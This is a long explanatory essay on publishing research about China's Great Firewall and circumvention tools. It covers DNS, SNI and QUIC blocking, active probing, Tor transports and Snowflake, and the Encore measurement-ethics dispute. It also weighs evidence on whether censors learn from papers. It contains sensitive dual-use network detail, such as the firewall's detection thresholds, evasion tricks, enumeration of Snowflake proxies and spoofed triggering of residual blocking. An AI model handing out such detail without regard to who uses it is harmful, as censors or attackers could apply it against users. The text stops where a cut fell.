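# Publishing internet censorship and circumvention research that censors can also use

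## How internet filtering and circumvention work, and why publishing is a dilemma

Many governments censor the internet by blocking or slowing access to websites and online services. The best-known censorship system is China's Great Firewall (GFW), which inspects traffic crossing the country's border and blocks some of it. People inside China get past the GFW with circumvention tools, software that reaches blocked sites, usually through a server outside the censored network.

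Batke and Edelson point out in *Censorship*, an explainer for the online magazine ChinaFile, that Beijing publishes no account of what it filters or how. Outsiders therefore learn about the Great Firewall mostly by experiment. Computer scientists send test traffic across the border and record what comes back and what disappears. They publish the results so that programmers can repair circumvention tools and the public can know what the state hides. But the censors, the officials and engineers who run the filter, can read the same papers. A paper explaining why a tool stopped working may help its developers fix it, but it may also show the censors what to block next. How much it helps either side depends on the technical details.

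### From the request to the block

Suppose someone in Chengdu types the domain name of a banned newspaper into a browser. To reach the site, the computer needs its IP address, the number routers use to deliver data, so it queries a DNS resolver, a server that looks up addresses by name. GFW devices near the border check the names in passing queries against a list. When a name matches, the device sends back a forged answer that contains a wrong address and lists the resolver as the sender. The forged answer usually arrives before the genuine one because it starts closer to the user, and the computer accepts the first answer and ignores the rest. The browser then connects to the wrong place and shows an error or an unrelated page.

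*Mind the IP Gap* (2025) dates the earliest documented forgeries to 2002. By 2024, according to a study that Batke and Edelson cite, the system was blocking nearly 1.1 million domain names. Fan, Sippe and colleagues reported in *Wallbleed* (2025) that at least three kinds of device forge replies, each with its own blocklist and quirks. These devices answer queries entering or leaving China, so a researcher abroad can send a query to an unused address there and know that any reply came from the GFW. This is much easier than keeping a test machine inside the country.

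Even if a user obtains the right address by some other means, equipment along the route can discard every packet (the small unit in which data travels) bound for a listed IP address. One address often serves many unrelated websites, so blocking it can block them all. *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (Wendzel, Volpert and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the method's limitations.

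If the address is not on the list, the browser opens an encrypted connection, which the GFW can still block. Encryption hides the page and its contents, but the browser must first send the site's name so that the server can present the right certificate. *A Survey of Worldwide Censorship Techniques* (Hall, Aaron and colleagues, 2023) explains that this field, the Server Name Indication (SNI), normally travels unencrypted at the very start of the connection. If the name is on the GFW's blocklist, the GFW sends forged "reset" packets, the ordinary signal for ending a connection.

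A newer protocol, QUIC, encrypts even the first packet, but anyone watching the line can derive the key for that packet from values they can see. Since April 7, 2024, the GFW has decrypted these first packets at scale and blocked connections based on the server name inside. Zohaib, Zao and colleagues (2025) established this in *Exposing and Circumventing SNI-based QUIC Censorship of the Great Firewall of China*, using test machines in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou.

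Residual blocking is blocking that continues between two machines for some minutes after a forbidden request. In the QUIC case, the GFW drops everything the user sends to the same port (a numbered channel) on the same server for 180 seconds, including packets of meaningless test data. This inconveniences users but helps researchers, who can confirm a block by making a few follow-up connections and checking that they all fail.

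What filtering equipment can do depends on where it sits. On-path devices receive a copy of the traffic through a second cable. They can read everything but cannot stop the original packets, so they have to inject forged packets that arrive before the real ones. In-path devices can drop traffic because it has to pass through them. In-path filtering takes more computing power, since a slow device would slow the whole line, and Batke and Edelson report that most Chinese equipment is on-path. The QUIC filter appears to combine the two. Zohaib and colleagues found that the offending first packet always reached its destination, and that the filter began dropping later packets after a delay of 60 milliseconds to 7.5 seconds. That pattern fits a device that reads a copy and then triggers a block elsewhere on the line.

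### Proxies, Tor and its disguises

The basic way past all these filters is a proxy, a server outside the country that fetches pages for the user. The GFW sees a connection to the proxy's address, not the newspaper's. Commercial virtual private networks (VPNs) work much the same way. But once the censor recognizes the proxy, it can block its address like any other.

Tor, a free anonymity network, passes traffic through at least three volunteer servers, or relays, so that no single relay has both the user's address and the destination. Tor publishes the list of its relays, and in September 2009 China's censors used the list to block them, according to the Tor Project's *The Tor Censorship Arms Race*. To get around such blocking, Tor offers bridges, which are entry servers kept off the public list. It hands out bridge addresses a few at a time, through a website and by email, so that anyone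 can get some but can't easily collect them all. This worked only partly, because the censors had collected and blocked one of the three batches of bridges by that same September and a second by March 2010. Users were left with private bridges and addresses passed between friends.

A secret address is also of little use if the traffic looks distinctive. Tor's encrypted connections opened with an unusual list of ciphers, and the GFW picked them out by it. Tor's developers then moved the job of disguise into pluggable transports, interchangeable layers that change how Tor traffic looks on the network:

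- obfs4 makes every byte look random and responds only to a client that proves it holds a secret belonging to that particular bridge.
- meek carries Tor traffic inside an encrypted connection to a large cloud provider, so that the censor sees the provider's name and not Tor's.
- Snowflake sends traffic through a large and constantly changing pool of proxies that volunteers run, many of them as browser extensions.

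Shadowsocks is a proxy protocol, separate from Tor, that was created by a Chinese programmer and that users can install on a server they rent abroad. Both Shadowsocks and obfs4 are fully encrypted protocols. Every byte they send looks random, so their traffic doesn't resemble any known protocol.

### Active probing and collateral damage

When circumvention traffic is disguised as ordinary traffic, a censor may suspect it but can't confirm what it is. Blocking on suspicion causes collateral damage, which is legitimate traffic that a censor blocks by mistake or knowingly accepts blocking to stop something else. A state that wants foreign trade, software updates and working cloud services has reason to limit this damage, and designers of circumvention tools try to ensure that blocking their tools would cause as much of it as possible.

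The GFW uses active probing to check connections that might be circumvention traffic. When its devices flag one, the censor connects to the suspected server itself, posing as a user. If the server answers in Tor's protocol, its address goes on the blocklist. In *Examining How the Great Firewall Discovers Hidden Circumvention Servers* (2015), Ensafi, Fifield and colleagues deliberately triggered these probes. They opened some 600 ports on one server in France to make it look like that many Tor bridges, connected to each from a machine in China, and drew 622 probing connections. The probes come from a large, shifting set of addresses, so a server cannot identify and ignore them by origin. Batke and Edelson write in *Blocking Circumvention Technologies* that since the mid-2010s some probes have arrived less than a second after the suspicious connection. As of March 2026, China was the only country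 known to have built such a system, according to *CensorLess* (2026).

Bridges running obfs3 accepted connections from anyone who used the protocol. Its successor, obfs4, addresses this by requiring clients to know a secret, so a censor who knows only a bridge's address cannot confirm that a bridge is there. *Censors' Delay in Blocking Circumvention Proxies* (2016) relied on this property for its experiments.

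In November 2021 the GFW began to block fully encrypted traffic in real time without probing first, which again raised the problem of collateral damage. In *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic*, Wu, Sippe and colleagues (2023) worked out the detection rules and ran them on live traffic at the University of Colorado, where the rules would have blocked about 0.6% of normal connections. The GFW reduced this damage by applying the rules to roughly a quarter of connections, and only to address ranges of popular data centers, where proxies tend to be. As a result, many proxy connections also got through.

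Outsiders don't know how much collateral damage a censor will accept, and the amount changes with politics. Iran broadly blocked encrypted traffic around the anniversary of its revolution in February 2012, then relented. *Network Traffic Obfuscation and Automated Internet Censorship* (Dixon, Ristenpart and Shrimpton, 2016) uses this case to argue that researchers have no good measure of a censor's tolerance for such damage. China cut Xinjiang off from the rest of the internet for about ten months from 2009. On August 20, 2025, the GFW unconditionally blocked the port that encrypted websites use, causing massive disruption, according to GFW Report's Telegram page headed *中国防火长城 (GFW) 已具备QUIC SNI审查能力* ("The GFW can now censor by QUIC SNI"). Collateral damage therefore discourages blocking but doesn't rule it out. This deterrent also depends on third parties. The trick behind meek worked because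 blocking it meant blocking Google or Amazon, until both companies changed their systems in 2018 to disallow it.

### Five kinds of finding

Research on internet censorship and circumvention produces five kinds of findings: what a censor blocks, how it detects and blocks traffic, ways to get around the blocking, weaknesses in circumvention tools, and flaws in the censor's equipment. Some are much riskier to publish than others.

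Lists of what the censor blocks look the most harmless. Journalists use them to document censorship, site owners to learn that they have lost their Chinese readers, and tool developers to find names that still get through. The censor already has the list but may not know its mistakes. A 2020 study showed that the GFW was blocking tens of thousands of innocuous sites whose names resembled banned ones; the ban on torproject.com, for instance, also blocked the unrelated mentorproject.com. The censor had corrected this sort of error by the time of the 2024 study. The timing does not prove that anyone in Beijing read the earlier paper, but the episode shows how a censor could use such research. The correction restored access to innocent sites, and it also let the state block its targets with less collateral damage. Zohaib and colleagues likewise found that many names on the QUIC blocklist belong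 to sites that do not support QUIC, and a censor could use that finding to remove unnecessary entries.

Findings about how the censor detects and blocks matter most to developers, who otherwise have to guess why their tool failed. Wu and colleagues recovered a simple set of rules. Random data has on average four of the eight bits in each byte set to 1. The GFW lets a connection through if the average in its first packet is 3.4 or lower, or 4.6 or higher, because such data is probably not random. It also exempts packets that contain enough printable text, or that begin like ordinary web traffic, and blocks the rest. China's censor learns little from the paper except how much outsiders have understood. A censor in another country can learn a detection method that needs little computing power and is already in use on a national scale, along with an estimate of its error rate.

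People who know how a block works can often see immediately how to get around it. Under the rules just described, a connection whose first six bytes are printable characters is not blocked. Wu and colleagues gave their suggestions to the developers of Shadowsocks, Outline, Psiphon and other tools, who began deploying them in January 2022. The fixes helped millions of people and reportedly still worked in China in February 2023. The censor can use the same finding to close the gap, but doing so may have drawbacks. Dropping the exemption for printable text would expose more legitimate traffic to blocking. The GFW's QUIC filter cannot read a site's name when the opening message is split across two packets, and fixing that would require storing and reassembling far more traffic. Whether a workaround survives publication therefore depends less on whether the censor understands it than on the drawbacks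 of blocking it.

Publishing a weakness in a circumvention tool gives the censor the advantage, because the censor can use it immediately and users are exposed until the developers fix it. The early transport obfs2 sent its encryption key at the start of each connection, so anyone watching could decrypt what followed and recognize Tor. *Evaluating Practical Enumeration and Blocking Attacks on the Snowflake Circumvention System* (Chen, Bocovich and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler weakness. The researchers ran two slow clients that kept asking Snowflake's matching server for proxies, and in 48 days they collected more than 21,000 proxy addresses in almost 1,000 networks. Blocking individual addresses wouldn't work for long, because the proxies change so quickly. Blocking whole networks would work better, since the top 1% of the observed networks, about ten of them, held over 30% of the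 observed proxies. Such a block would also cut off about 2.5% of the top million web sites, but none of the 100 most popular. These results are close to a plan of attack, with an estimate of the collateral damage, but Snowflake's maintainers needed them too. Chen and colleagues shared the results with the maintainers and worked with them on countermeasures, some of which are now in the software.

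Flaws in the censor's equipment are an unusual case because researchers would have to rely on their adversary to fix them. Wallbleed, a bug that Fan and colleagues studied from October 2021, made certain GFW devices attach up to 125 bytes of their own memory to a forged DNS answer. Until the censor finished patching it in March 2024, researchers could use it to see how the devices work inside, but anyone else who found it could read fragments of strangers' internet traffic. The QUIC filter has one flaw that weakens censorship and another that can harm users. A moderate flood of packets overloads the filter, so more forbidden connections succeed. But an attacker who forges sender addresses can also trigger residual blocking between machines that never made a forbidden request, and could cut users in China off from every DNS server abroad. Keeping both flaws secret would preserve the gap in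 the censorship, but it would also leave ordinary people open to attack.

### Who reads the papers

Researchers write mostly for tool developers. Users seldom need to read the papers, and many depend on services that scholars have hardly studied. *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China* (Habib, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,667 people in China who bypass the Great Firewall. Fifty-five percent used "airports", which are underground commercial proxy subscriptions, and the same share ran their own proxy (respondents could name several methods). They were recruited through circumvention forums, so they are probably more technical than the average user. Research reaches people like these mainly through the open-source software their services run on. Journalists and advocates read the papers for the public record they provide.

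By 2016, censors were inspecting Tor's source code as soon as it appeared and blocking the proxies listed in it before the official release, as Batke and Edelson recount. Censors also buy filtering technology from commercial suppliers. According to the Tor Project, Tunisia used the foreign filtering product SmartFilter at a discount. Wu and colleagues note that vendors of filtering equipment have learned to recognize and block meek. China has its own suppliers, including Geedge Networks, whose internal files leaked in 2025. A supplier that serves several governments is more worrying than any single censor because it can carry one published method into all of their networks.

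A researcher who starts work in this field faces a series of choices, roughly in this order:

1. How to collect the data, given that a test request for a banned site may come from the connection of someone the police can find.
2. Whether the censor is likely to learn anything from the paper that it does not already know.
3. If it is, whether the censor or the users and developers will gain more.
4. For those who build tools, whether to rely on secrecy or on an open design, one meant to stay secure when everything except keys and addresses is public.
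5. Which developers to tell before publication, and how long to give them.
6. Whether to report a flaw in the censor's equipment to the censor.
7. How much detail, code and data to release, and under whose name.

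## Collecting the data without endangering people: the Encore dispute

A researcher who wants to know whether people in Tehran can open a banned site usually has to test it from someone's internet connection there. Parts of the GFW can be tested from abroad because they react to traffic from outside China. Elsewhere, researchers long depended on volunteers to install test software, and few people volunteered. In 2014 Sam Burnett and Nick Feamster, two computer scientists at Georgia Tech, got around the shortage with Encore, a system that ran tests in the browsers of people who did not know they were taking part.

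### How Encore worked

Web pages routinely include pictures, style sheets and scripts from other sites. Browsers generally stop a page from reading material that belongs to another site, but they let the page display it, and the page can tell whether a picture loaded. Burnett and Feamster (2015), in *Encore*, turned this small leak into a test for blocking:

1. A website owner who supported the project added one line of code to a page.
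2. When someone opened the page, that line made their browser fetch a short program from Encore's server.
3. The program had the browser load a tiny picture from the site under test, often the icon that appears in a browser tab, and kept it invisible.
4. The browser signaled to the program whether the picture had loaded or failed.
5. The program reported the result to the researchers.

The visitor noticed nothing unless they read the page's source code.

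To test a single page rather than a whole site, Encore loaded the page in an invisible frame and then timed how long the browser took to load one of the page's images. A browser can load an image it has just downloaded from its cache within tens of milliseconds, while a fresh download usually takes at least 50 milliseconds longer. A fast load therefore meant that the page had loaded successfully. This method used much more of the visitor's bandwidth, so Burnett and Feamster limited it to small pages and could test fewer than 10% of the addresses they examined.

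One image failing to load proves little, since a bad Wi-Fi connection looks the same as a block. Burnett and Feamster assumed that without filtering at least 70% of attempts would succeed. If *x* of *n* attempts in a country succeeded, they calculated the probability of getting *x* or fewer successes at that rate. They counted the site as blocked there if the probability was 5% or less and the site passed the same test in other countries. With ten attempts, a site could count as blocked only if at most four succeeded. The test confirmed the well-known blocking of YouTube in China, Iran and Pakistan, and of Twitter and Facebook in China and Iran, but it could not show how the blocking worked.

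Encore collected data on a new scale, with 141,626 measurements from 88,260 IP addresses in 170 countries between May 2014 and January 2015. Egypt, Iran, Pakistan, Turkey and Saudi Arabia each contributed more than 100 measurements. As few as 17 website owners may have supplied all the measurements, though Burnett and Feamster thought the true number was higher. Even a professor's home page, which had 1,171 visits in February 2014, drew 16% of its visitors from countries with well-known filtering.

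### From 300 addresses to three sites

When Encore began collecting data in March 2014, it tested more than 300 web addresses from Herdict, a project that gathers public reports of blocked sites. Herdict's list included human rights and press freedom organizations. According to the Encore case study in the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, Ben Zevenbergen, then a graduate student, contacted the team soon after the launch. He worried that people in some countries could get into trouble if their computers tried to visit sensitive sites, and none of them had agreed to the risk.

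Burnett and Feamster published a timeline of what followed. On April 2 they cut the list to site icons because they had too few measurements per address. On May 5 they cut it again "out of ethical concern", to icons on only a few sites. The published results cover Facebook, YouTube and Twitter. So many pages carry a Like button, an embedded video or a Twitter feed that browsers constantly contact these three sites without the user asking, and one more request adds little risk.

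After shortening the list, the researchers still submitted papers with results from earlier versions. Two days after the May cut, they sent the Internet Measurement Conference a paper with results from the original March list. A September submission to another conference used the April list. Only the version they sent to SIGCOMM, a leading networking conference, in January 2015 kept to the May list. Visitors in the first weeks had already been exposed to any risk the longer list carried.

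The narrower list also removed much of the reason for building Encore. *Augur*, a later paper on a rival method, points out that browser-based tests are suitable for wide use only on sites that add minimal risk, which limits what they can discover. The sites whose status is unknown tend to be obscure, and a request for an obscure banned site stands out.

### What the review boards and the conference decided

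In the United States, the usual check on such a project is an institutional review board (IRB), a university committee that approves research involving human subjects. Georgia Tech's IRB concluded in informal talks before the launch that Encore needed no review. Skeptical comments from the measurement conference led the researchers to ask again, and in September 2014 the IRB officially declined to review the project. Feamster then moved to Princeton, whose IRB considered the project at the request of SIGCOMM's chairs and reached the same conclusion in February 2015.

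Both boards applied a federal definition under which a human subject is a living person about whom the researcher obtains data through intervention or interaction, or obtains identifiable private information. Encore's data described filters, so by this definition it had no human subjects. In *No Encore for Encore?*, the computer scientist Narayanan and Zevenbergen, who had earlier raised the alarm, saw a gap in this definition. It comes from medical and behavioral research, and its drafters probably never imagined a study that would cause someone else, here the censor, to collect data about a person. Narayanan and Zevenbergen also noted that regulators disagreed about whether an IP address identifies anyone.

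SIGCOMM's program committee, the researchers who choose its papers, accepted *Encore* after a heated debate and printed a statement above it, which the conference had never done before. The committee appreciated the technical work but endorsed neither the technique nor the experiments. It explained that the researchers had consulted their IRBs and neither board had objected. Under the conference's rules, it would have rejected the paper without review if they had not consulted the boards or if either had found the work unethical. The field also had no accepted guidelines on such experiments. The committee wanted future guidelines to forbid experiments that expose users to an "appreciable risk of substantial harm absent informed consent".

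The weak point in this reasoning is how the committee interpreted the IRBs' decisions. Both boards declined to review Encore because they considered it outside their remit, so no official body had weighed the danger to a visitor in Iran before the experiments ran.

### The objections and the replies

Narayanan and Zevenbergen report three objections from the committee: a user could face punishment in a country without due process, the requests did not reflect anything the user had meant to do, and most people living under censorship would probably have refused if asked.

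There was little evidence on whether Encore exposed people to punishment. Roger Dingledine, the leader of the Tor Project, had observed "little reprisal against passive consumers of information", and most known prosecutions were of people who wrote things online. But Narayanan and Zevenbergen found little information on how often states punish people merely for trying to open a banned page. They thought the risk depended on the site. An extra request to Facebook is hard to notice among thousands of others, but repeated requests to a banned religious site may stand out. Zevenbergen (2015), in *Ethics in Networked Systems Research*, gives the example of someone in Beijing whose laptop, without their knowledge, keeps requesting the website of Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement. The lack of known punishments is therefore a fair defense of the three-site version of Encore but a much weaker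 defense of the original list.

Burnett and Feamster answered the objection about intent by pointing to ordinary browsing, where malware and advertising trackers already make requests that users didn't choose. An average top-50 website at the time contained 64 tracking mechanisms, and some trackers called others in chains half a dozen deep. US research rules treat a risk as "minimal" if it is no greater than the risks of daily life, and by that standard a hidden request to YouTube looks harmless. The committee replied that advertising requests at least notionally follow from the user's decision to visit a page. Narayanan and Zevenbergen worried that researchers would start an "ethical race to the bottom" if they took online tracking as their standard, since tracking already violates what users expect and universities have obligations that advertisers may not feel.

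Consent was the most difficult issue. Burnett and Feamster said that asking for it would mean explaining cross-origin requests to strangers in dozens of languages, and that the number of participants would collapse. They also argued that consent shifts some responsibility away from the researcher without ever lowering the danger to the user, and may even increase that danger, because someone who agreed to a test can no longer truthfully say they knew nothing about it. Narayanan and Zevenbergen doubted that this deniability is worth much where courts are not independent. If the committee was right that most people would refuse, then the researchers were mostly enrolling people who would have said no, a problem that the practical argument does not address.

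In a 2014 survey, most respondents thought unrestricted use of Encore would be highly unethical, which suggests that the committee may have been right. Burnett and Feamster objected that the survey had not explained the risks of ordinary browsing, the benefits of the research or the safer ways of running it. Encore's own website told visitors that they had performed measurements and linked to a way to opt out, but it advised other website owners that they probably did not have to tell their visitors. Narayanan and Zevenbergen suggested a prominent notice like the cookie banners on European websites. That would have been more honest, but it would also have reduced visitors' deniability.

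These concerns had to be weighed against the public benefit of better data on filtering. The older way of collecting such data also endangered the activists and researchers who ran tests themselves. Narayanan and Zevenbergen judged that the benefits were significant and the harms could be mitigated. They found no breach of US law but could not say the same for every country where the code had run. They did not say whether the study should have gone ahead.

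### Danger to bystanders, and a question for conferences

The Encore dispute was about danger to bystanders, not help to censors, who already knew about the blocking that Encore measured, such as Iran's blocking of Twitter. Any harm Encore caused would have happened while its code was running, before any reviewer saw the paper. Burnett and Feamster acknowledged one separate risk from publication, that an attacker could copy the technique to make other people's browsers request incriminating pages. They saw this as a reason for browser makers to tighten their rules.

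A conference that receives such a paper can no longer protect the people in the experiment and can only decide whether to publish work whose methods it does not endorse. The arguments for publishing Encore were that its creators had followed the rules of the time and that other researchers could hardly debate a method they had not read about. But a paper at a leading conference helps its researchers' careers, and a disclaimer at the top does little to reduce that benefit, so other teams may conclude that risky methods are rewarded. Narayanan and Zevenbergen warned that strictness could do harm too, because unpredictable rejections could scare researchers away from whole areas of work, including studies that a proper review would have approved. They also doubted that program committees were suited to making these decisions, since a new committee forms for each conference, few members have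 training in ethics, and nobody keeps a record of how earlier committees decided.

SIGCOMM held a workshop on these problems in August 2015, with 55 participants from computer science, law, philosophy and the social sciences. Zevenbergen reports that they mainly proposed replacing the single verdict at the end with a continuing conversation between researchers and whoever reviews them. They also suggested a list of basic ethical questions to answer before a study starts, and a small trial run that people who know the country could then discuss. The basic question for conferences stayed open, and a decade later the Wallbleed researchers were in a dispute with reviewers over their own IRB.

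### The principles researchers now cite

Most censorship researchers now refer to the Menlo Report, US guidance from 2012 that adapts the ethics of medical research to computing. It has four principles:

- **Respect for persons** means letting people decide for themselves whether to take part, normally through informed consent. It also covers people who are not the target of a study but whom the study affects.
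- **Beneficence** means identifying the likely harms and benefits, reducing the harms as far as possible, and weighing what remains against the benefits.
- **Justice** means that the people who bear the risks should also share in the benefits.
- **Respect for law and public interest** means obeying the law, being open about methods and taking responsibility for the consequences.

The principles are hard to apply to a test that runs in 170 countries. Researchers are supposed to identify everyone a study might affect, but Narayanan and Zevenbergen point out that Encore could affect any internet user. Computer scientists also admire systems that grow without extra effort, whereas medical researchers try to use as few subjects as they can.

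In practice, researchers who cannot get consent rely on beneficence. For *Understanding Routing-Induced Censorship Changes Globally*, for example, Bhaskar and Pearce (2024) tested one banned domain per machine, used the same domain throughout a country, and chose it by hand to avoid dangerous subjects such as terrorism. They sampled a limited number of machines in each network and never caused any of them to contact a banned site. They also appealed to the principle of justice, arguing that the results would lead to better circumvention tools for the populations that bore the risk. The weakness of this approach is that the researchers who weigh the risks against the benefits want the study to happen.

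*Ethical Concerns for Censorship Measurement*, a three-page workshop paper by Jones, Ensafi, Feamster and colleagues (2015), applied this thinking to censorship. Researchers can travel to a country with test software, give the software to people who live there, or use devices already in place. Travel yields only a snapshot and puts the researcher at risk, while local volunteers can test continuously but bear the danger themselves. Existing devices give the widest coverage, but their owners may not know about the tests. Jones and colleagues warned that a legal method may not be safe, because the officials who read network logs may misunderstand them or be looking for an excuse to punish someone. They also repeated the argument that asking for consent can increase the danger. A decade later, *Mind the IP Gap* used that argument to explain why its researchers had not contacted the operators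 of the DNS resolvers they tested, since an operator who answered would have acknowledged the test or even become an active participant.

IRBs have not fixed the weakness in ethics review that Encore exposed. For *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement* (2025), Amin, Athar and colleagues interviewed 16 members of one European research group. Many felt that review boards lacked the technical knowledge to spot hidden risks and often approved projects without fully understanding them. Some used the Menlo Report as a baseline, but they relied more on supervisors, colleagues and the ethics sections of published papers. One group may not be typical, and its members have an interest in light supervision, but their complaint matches what happened with Encore.

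### How researchers collect data now

Most newer designs try to keep the sensitive request away from private individuals. In the simplest, used in the QUIC study, researchers control the machines at both ends, so no stranger's connection is involved. But the servers that researchers can rent are in data centers, and Burnett and Feamster warned that home and mobile connections can face quite different filtering. Some countries have no suitable servers for rent, and some outlaw commercial VPNs, the other common way to get a foreign connection.

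If a filter also reacts to traffic from outside the country, researchers can test it without anyone inside sending anything. *ProtoScan* (2025) describes tests in which machines in countries that do not censor send packets across the border to trigger the filter. Each packet still has a destination, which may be somebody's computer, but researchers can make it expire before it arrives. Every packet carries a counter, the time to live, which each router reduces by one, and the router that brings it to zero discards the packet. Researchers can set the counter high enough for the packet to pass the filter but too low for it to reach its destination. Wendzel and colleagues cover a tool called CenTrace that uses such packets. By raising the counter one step at a time, researchers can also find where on the route the blocking happens.

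An expiring packet can't be used to detect equipment beyond the point where it expires, and results vary with the route. Bhaskar and Pearce, who also traced routes by raising the counter, found that changing only the sender's address or port could send packets along a different path and change the result in 17 of the 21 countries they studied. Between the same two machines, researchers could detect up to twice as much censorship with some combinations of address and port as with others. Preliminary checks of 249 countries and territories found censorship that Bhaskar and Pearce could measure from outside in only those 21.

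Nourin, Rye and colleagues (2025), in *Is Nobody There?*, went further and sent their packets to unused addresses. Their system, Mint, first checks one random address in each block of 256. If anything answers, Mint skips the whole block. If nothing does, it sends fragments of a web connection that contain a banned name. Many filters are built to tolerate missing packets, so they act as if they had missed the start of the connection and block it. Mint triggered interference in 212 countries. This is consistent with the figure of 21, because Nourin and colleagues counted any interference, including by corporate firewalls, and included a country if even one block was affected.

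Mint works only where filters act on incoming traffic and do not require a complete connection. For ordinary web requests, it got a reaction from 8.6% of the IPv4 address blocks it could probe. Some risk remains, since an unused address can pass to a customer between the check and the test. To find out how many filters react to incoming traffic, Nourin and colleagues ran a separate experiment that sent requests for banned sites to more than 48 million live servers, some of them probably in people's homes. They argued that receiving such a request is much less incriminating than making one. They also sent every server a request for the researchers' own web page, which explained the study and let people opt out. Their IRB had ruled that the work was not human subjects research, the same answer the Encore team got.

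Censored Planet, a platform for remote measurement, uses live machines but tries to choose ones that belong to institutions. A keynote speaker at NDSS (2023), a network security symposium, outlined the techniques it combines. One asks open DNS resolvers inside a country about a banned name and checks the answers. Another sends a request that names a banned site to an echo server, which sends back whatever it receives, and a filter on the line may react. The speaker counted 7 million open resolvers and 2 billion web servers as potential test points. Researchers can use only a small part of these, because many open resolvers are home routers, and a censor might blame the household. Restricting tests to institutional machines leaves out many of the home and mobile networks that most people use. Researchers also have to limit the number of sites they test to avoid overloading other people's equipment.

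The remaining option is to ask volunteers to run the tests. The Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI) gives them software that tests sites from their own phones and computers, after warning them of the risks. Some academic projects add a formal review. In *Ethics of Censorship Measurement*, a message to an OONI mailing list, Nishihata (2015) explained that the ICLab project had needed an ethics board's approval before running any measurements, and that it obtained informed consent from volunteers. Volunteers provide a view from ordinary connections that the other methods lack, including in countries where filters ignore traffic from outside. But they still face danger, and Jones and Feamster (2015), in *Can censorship measurements be safe(r)?*, looked for ways to reduce the risk to people who had consented but thought it almost certainly impossible to eliminate.

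Volunteers are also scarcest in the places researchers know least about. Nourin and colleagues found that OONI struggles to recruit them in countries that are small, poorly connected or extremely repressive, and that it commonly tests fewer than 100 addresses on each device at a time. Turkmenistan went largely unstudied for years because it had almost no volunteers, commercial VPNs or usable servers. Researchers abroad conducted the first broad survey of its filtering by sending packets to nearly every address in the country.

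## Judging whether censors learn from published research

Before publishing data, a researcher has to judge whether it will teach the censor anything. People who think censors learn from published research usually cite cases in which a paper described a flaw in the GFW and the flaw later disappeared. The flaw could also have disappeared because the GFW's engineers found it themselves or replaced the equipment for some other reason.

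### What would count as evidence

Dates are the first thing to check. The GFW must have changed after the paper came out, and somebody must have tested it shortly before and shortly after the change. If two years pass between tests, many things other than the paper could have caused the change.

It also helps to have a control, which is something similar that the paper did not mention. If a paper lists ten faulty rules and the censor's engineers repair those ten but leave a hundred similar ones, they probably worked from the list. If they repair the others at the same time, they may simply have rewritten the software.

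Censors can also learn without published research. They can run circumvention tools, read the source code, watch their own blocks fail and hear complaints from the owners of wrongly blocked sites. They look at popular tools first. Researchers also prefer to study popular tools, so a tool's popularity may lead to both a paper and a block without one causing the other.

Governments often tighten filtering around anniversaries and major meetings and relax it afterwards. The GFW stopped blocking fully encrypted traffic in March 2023 and changed again on March 13, 2025. China's parliament holds its annual session in March, so the political calendar could explain either change.

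All these checks help estimate how much more likely the change was if the censor had read the paper than if it had not. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of engineers who read about a flaw fix it within three years, compared with 40% of those who have not read about it. Seeing the fix in that time then only doubles the odds that the censor's engineers read the paper. If anyone running the system would have fixed the flaw anyway, the fix is no evidence that they read it.

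### Flaws that disappeared after publication

The best-documented correction concerns the GFW's forged DNS answers. *How Great is the Great Firewall?* (Hoang, Niaki and colleagues, 2021) introduced GFWatch, which sends queries from a university network in the United States to two machines in China that run no DNS service. From April to December 2020, GFWatch tested 534 million domain names and found 311,000 that the GFW censored. The researchers then added random letters before and after each censored name and tested the variants to work out which rule blocked it.

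The rule that blocked torproject.org also blocked mentorproject.org because it lacked a dot before "torproject" to limit it to the site and its subdomains. Sloppy rules like this blocked about 41,000 unrelated domains. Three of them, for 919.com, jetos.com and 33a.com, blocked 15,000.

The paper, published in August 2021, listed the worst rules. Several of the same researchers then built GFWeb, which tests the GFW's web filters, and ran it from February 2022 to September 2023. *GFWeb* (Hoang, Dalek and colleagues, 2024) reported that nine of the ten worst rules now had the missing dot.

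Although the corrections look like a censor working through the researchers' list, Hoang and colleagues do not date them, and they could have been made at any time between January 2021, before the paper appeared, and September 2023. The censor could also have found the errors without the paper, since the missing dot is an elementary mistake and a routine review or complaints would turn up the ten worst rules first. The repair seems to have gone well beyond those ten. GFWeb found few over-broad rules in any of the three filters it examined, although one for archive.today remained in the filter for unencrypted web traffic.

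GFWatch kept testing every day after the paper came out, so its records could show when each rule changed. If the listed rules changed first, the censor probably used the list. If thousands of rules changed on the same day, a software rewrite is the better explanation.

The GFWeb team noticed that the GFW had repaired another weakness. A circumvention tool can hide a site's name by splitting the browser's opening message into pieces and sending them out of order, as long as the filter cannot reassemble them. An earlier paper had reported that the GFW's filter for encrypted web traffic could not do so, but by the time the GFWeb team wrote, the filter could reassemble the pieces and block the connection based on the site's name.

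Again the change is undated, and the GFW had been moving in this direction for years. It had tracked whole connections since 2007, and researchers had seen it reassemble packets in other traffic by 2013, according to *SoK*, a 2016 survey by Tschantz, Afroz and colleagues. If the engineers did learn this from a paper, they didn't apply it to the newer QUIC filter, which a split message still defeats.

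Geneva, a program that automatically searches for ways around a censor, is a more speculative case. It alters packets at random, tests each alteration against the live filter, and combines the ones that get through into new ones. It needs a reliable signal that an attempt has failed, and in China that signal was usually the forged reset.

Hoang and colleagues found about 1,000 site names that the GFW blocked only when the request came from inside China. After blocking a request, the GFW silently dropped everything the same user sent to the same port on that server for up to 350 seconds. Earlier studies had recorded a penalty of 90 seconds of forged resets. A program like Geneva would lose almost six minutes after each failed attempt, and it could wrongly record the missing reset as a success.

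The GFWeb team wrote that this was "perhaps" a response to automated evasion tools. Amich and colleagues had published the idea in *Adversarial Detection of Censorship Measurements*, where they trained classifiers to recognize Geneva's test traffic and studied how Geneva would perform against a censor that reacted to that traffic.

Still, most of the 1,000 names belonged to Google or to circumvention services, which the state has reason to block more firmly for everybody. Someone running Geneva could choose any of the other blocked names and get resets as before. The GFW had also silently dropped traffic in earlier campaigns against fully encrypted connections and encrypted site names, so it may just have extended a method it already used. Nobody knows when the dropping began, because no one had tested this filter on such a scale before.

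### Encrypted site names

Encrypted SNI (ESNI) was a proposed internet standard for hiding the site name. In 2020 researchers published a report on how the GFW blocked ESNI and how users could get around the block.

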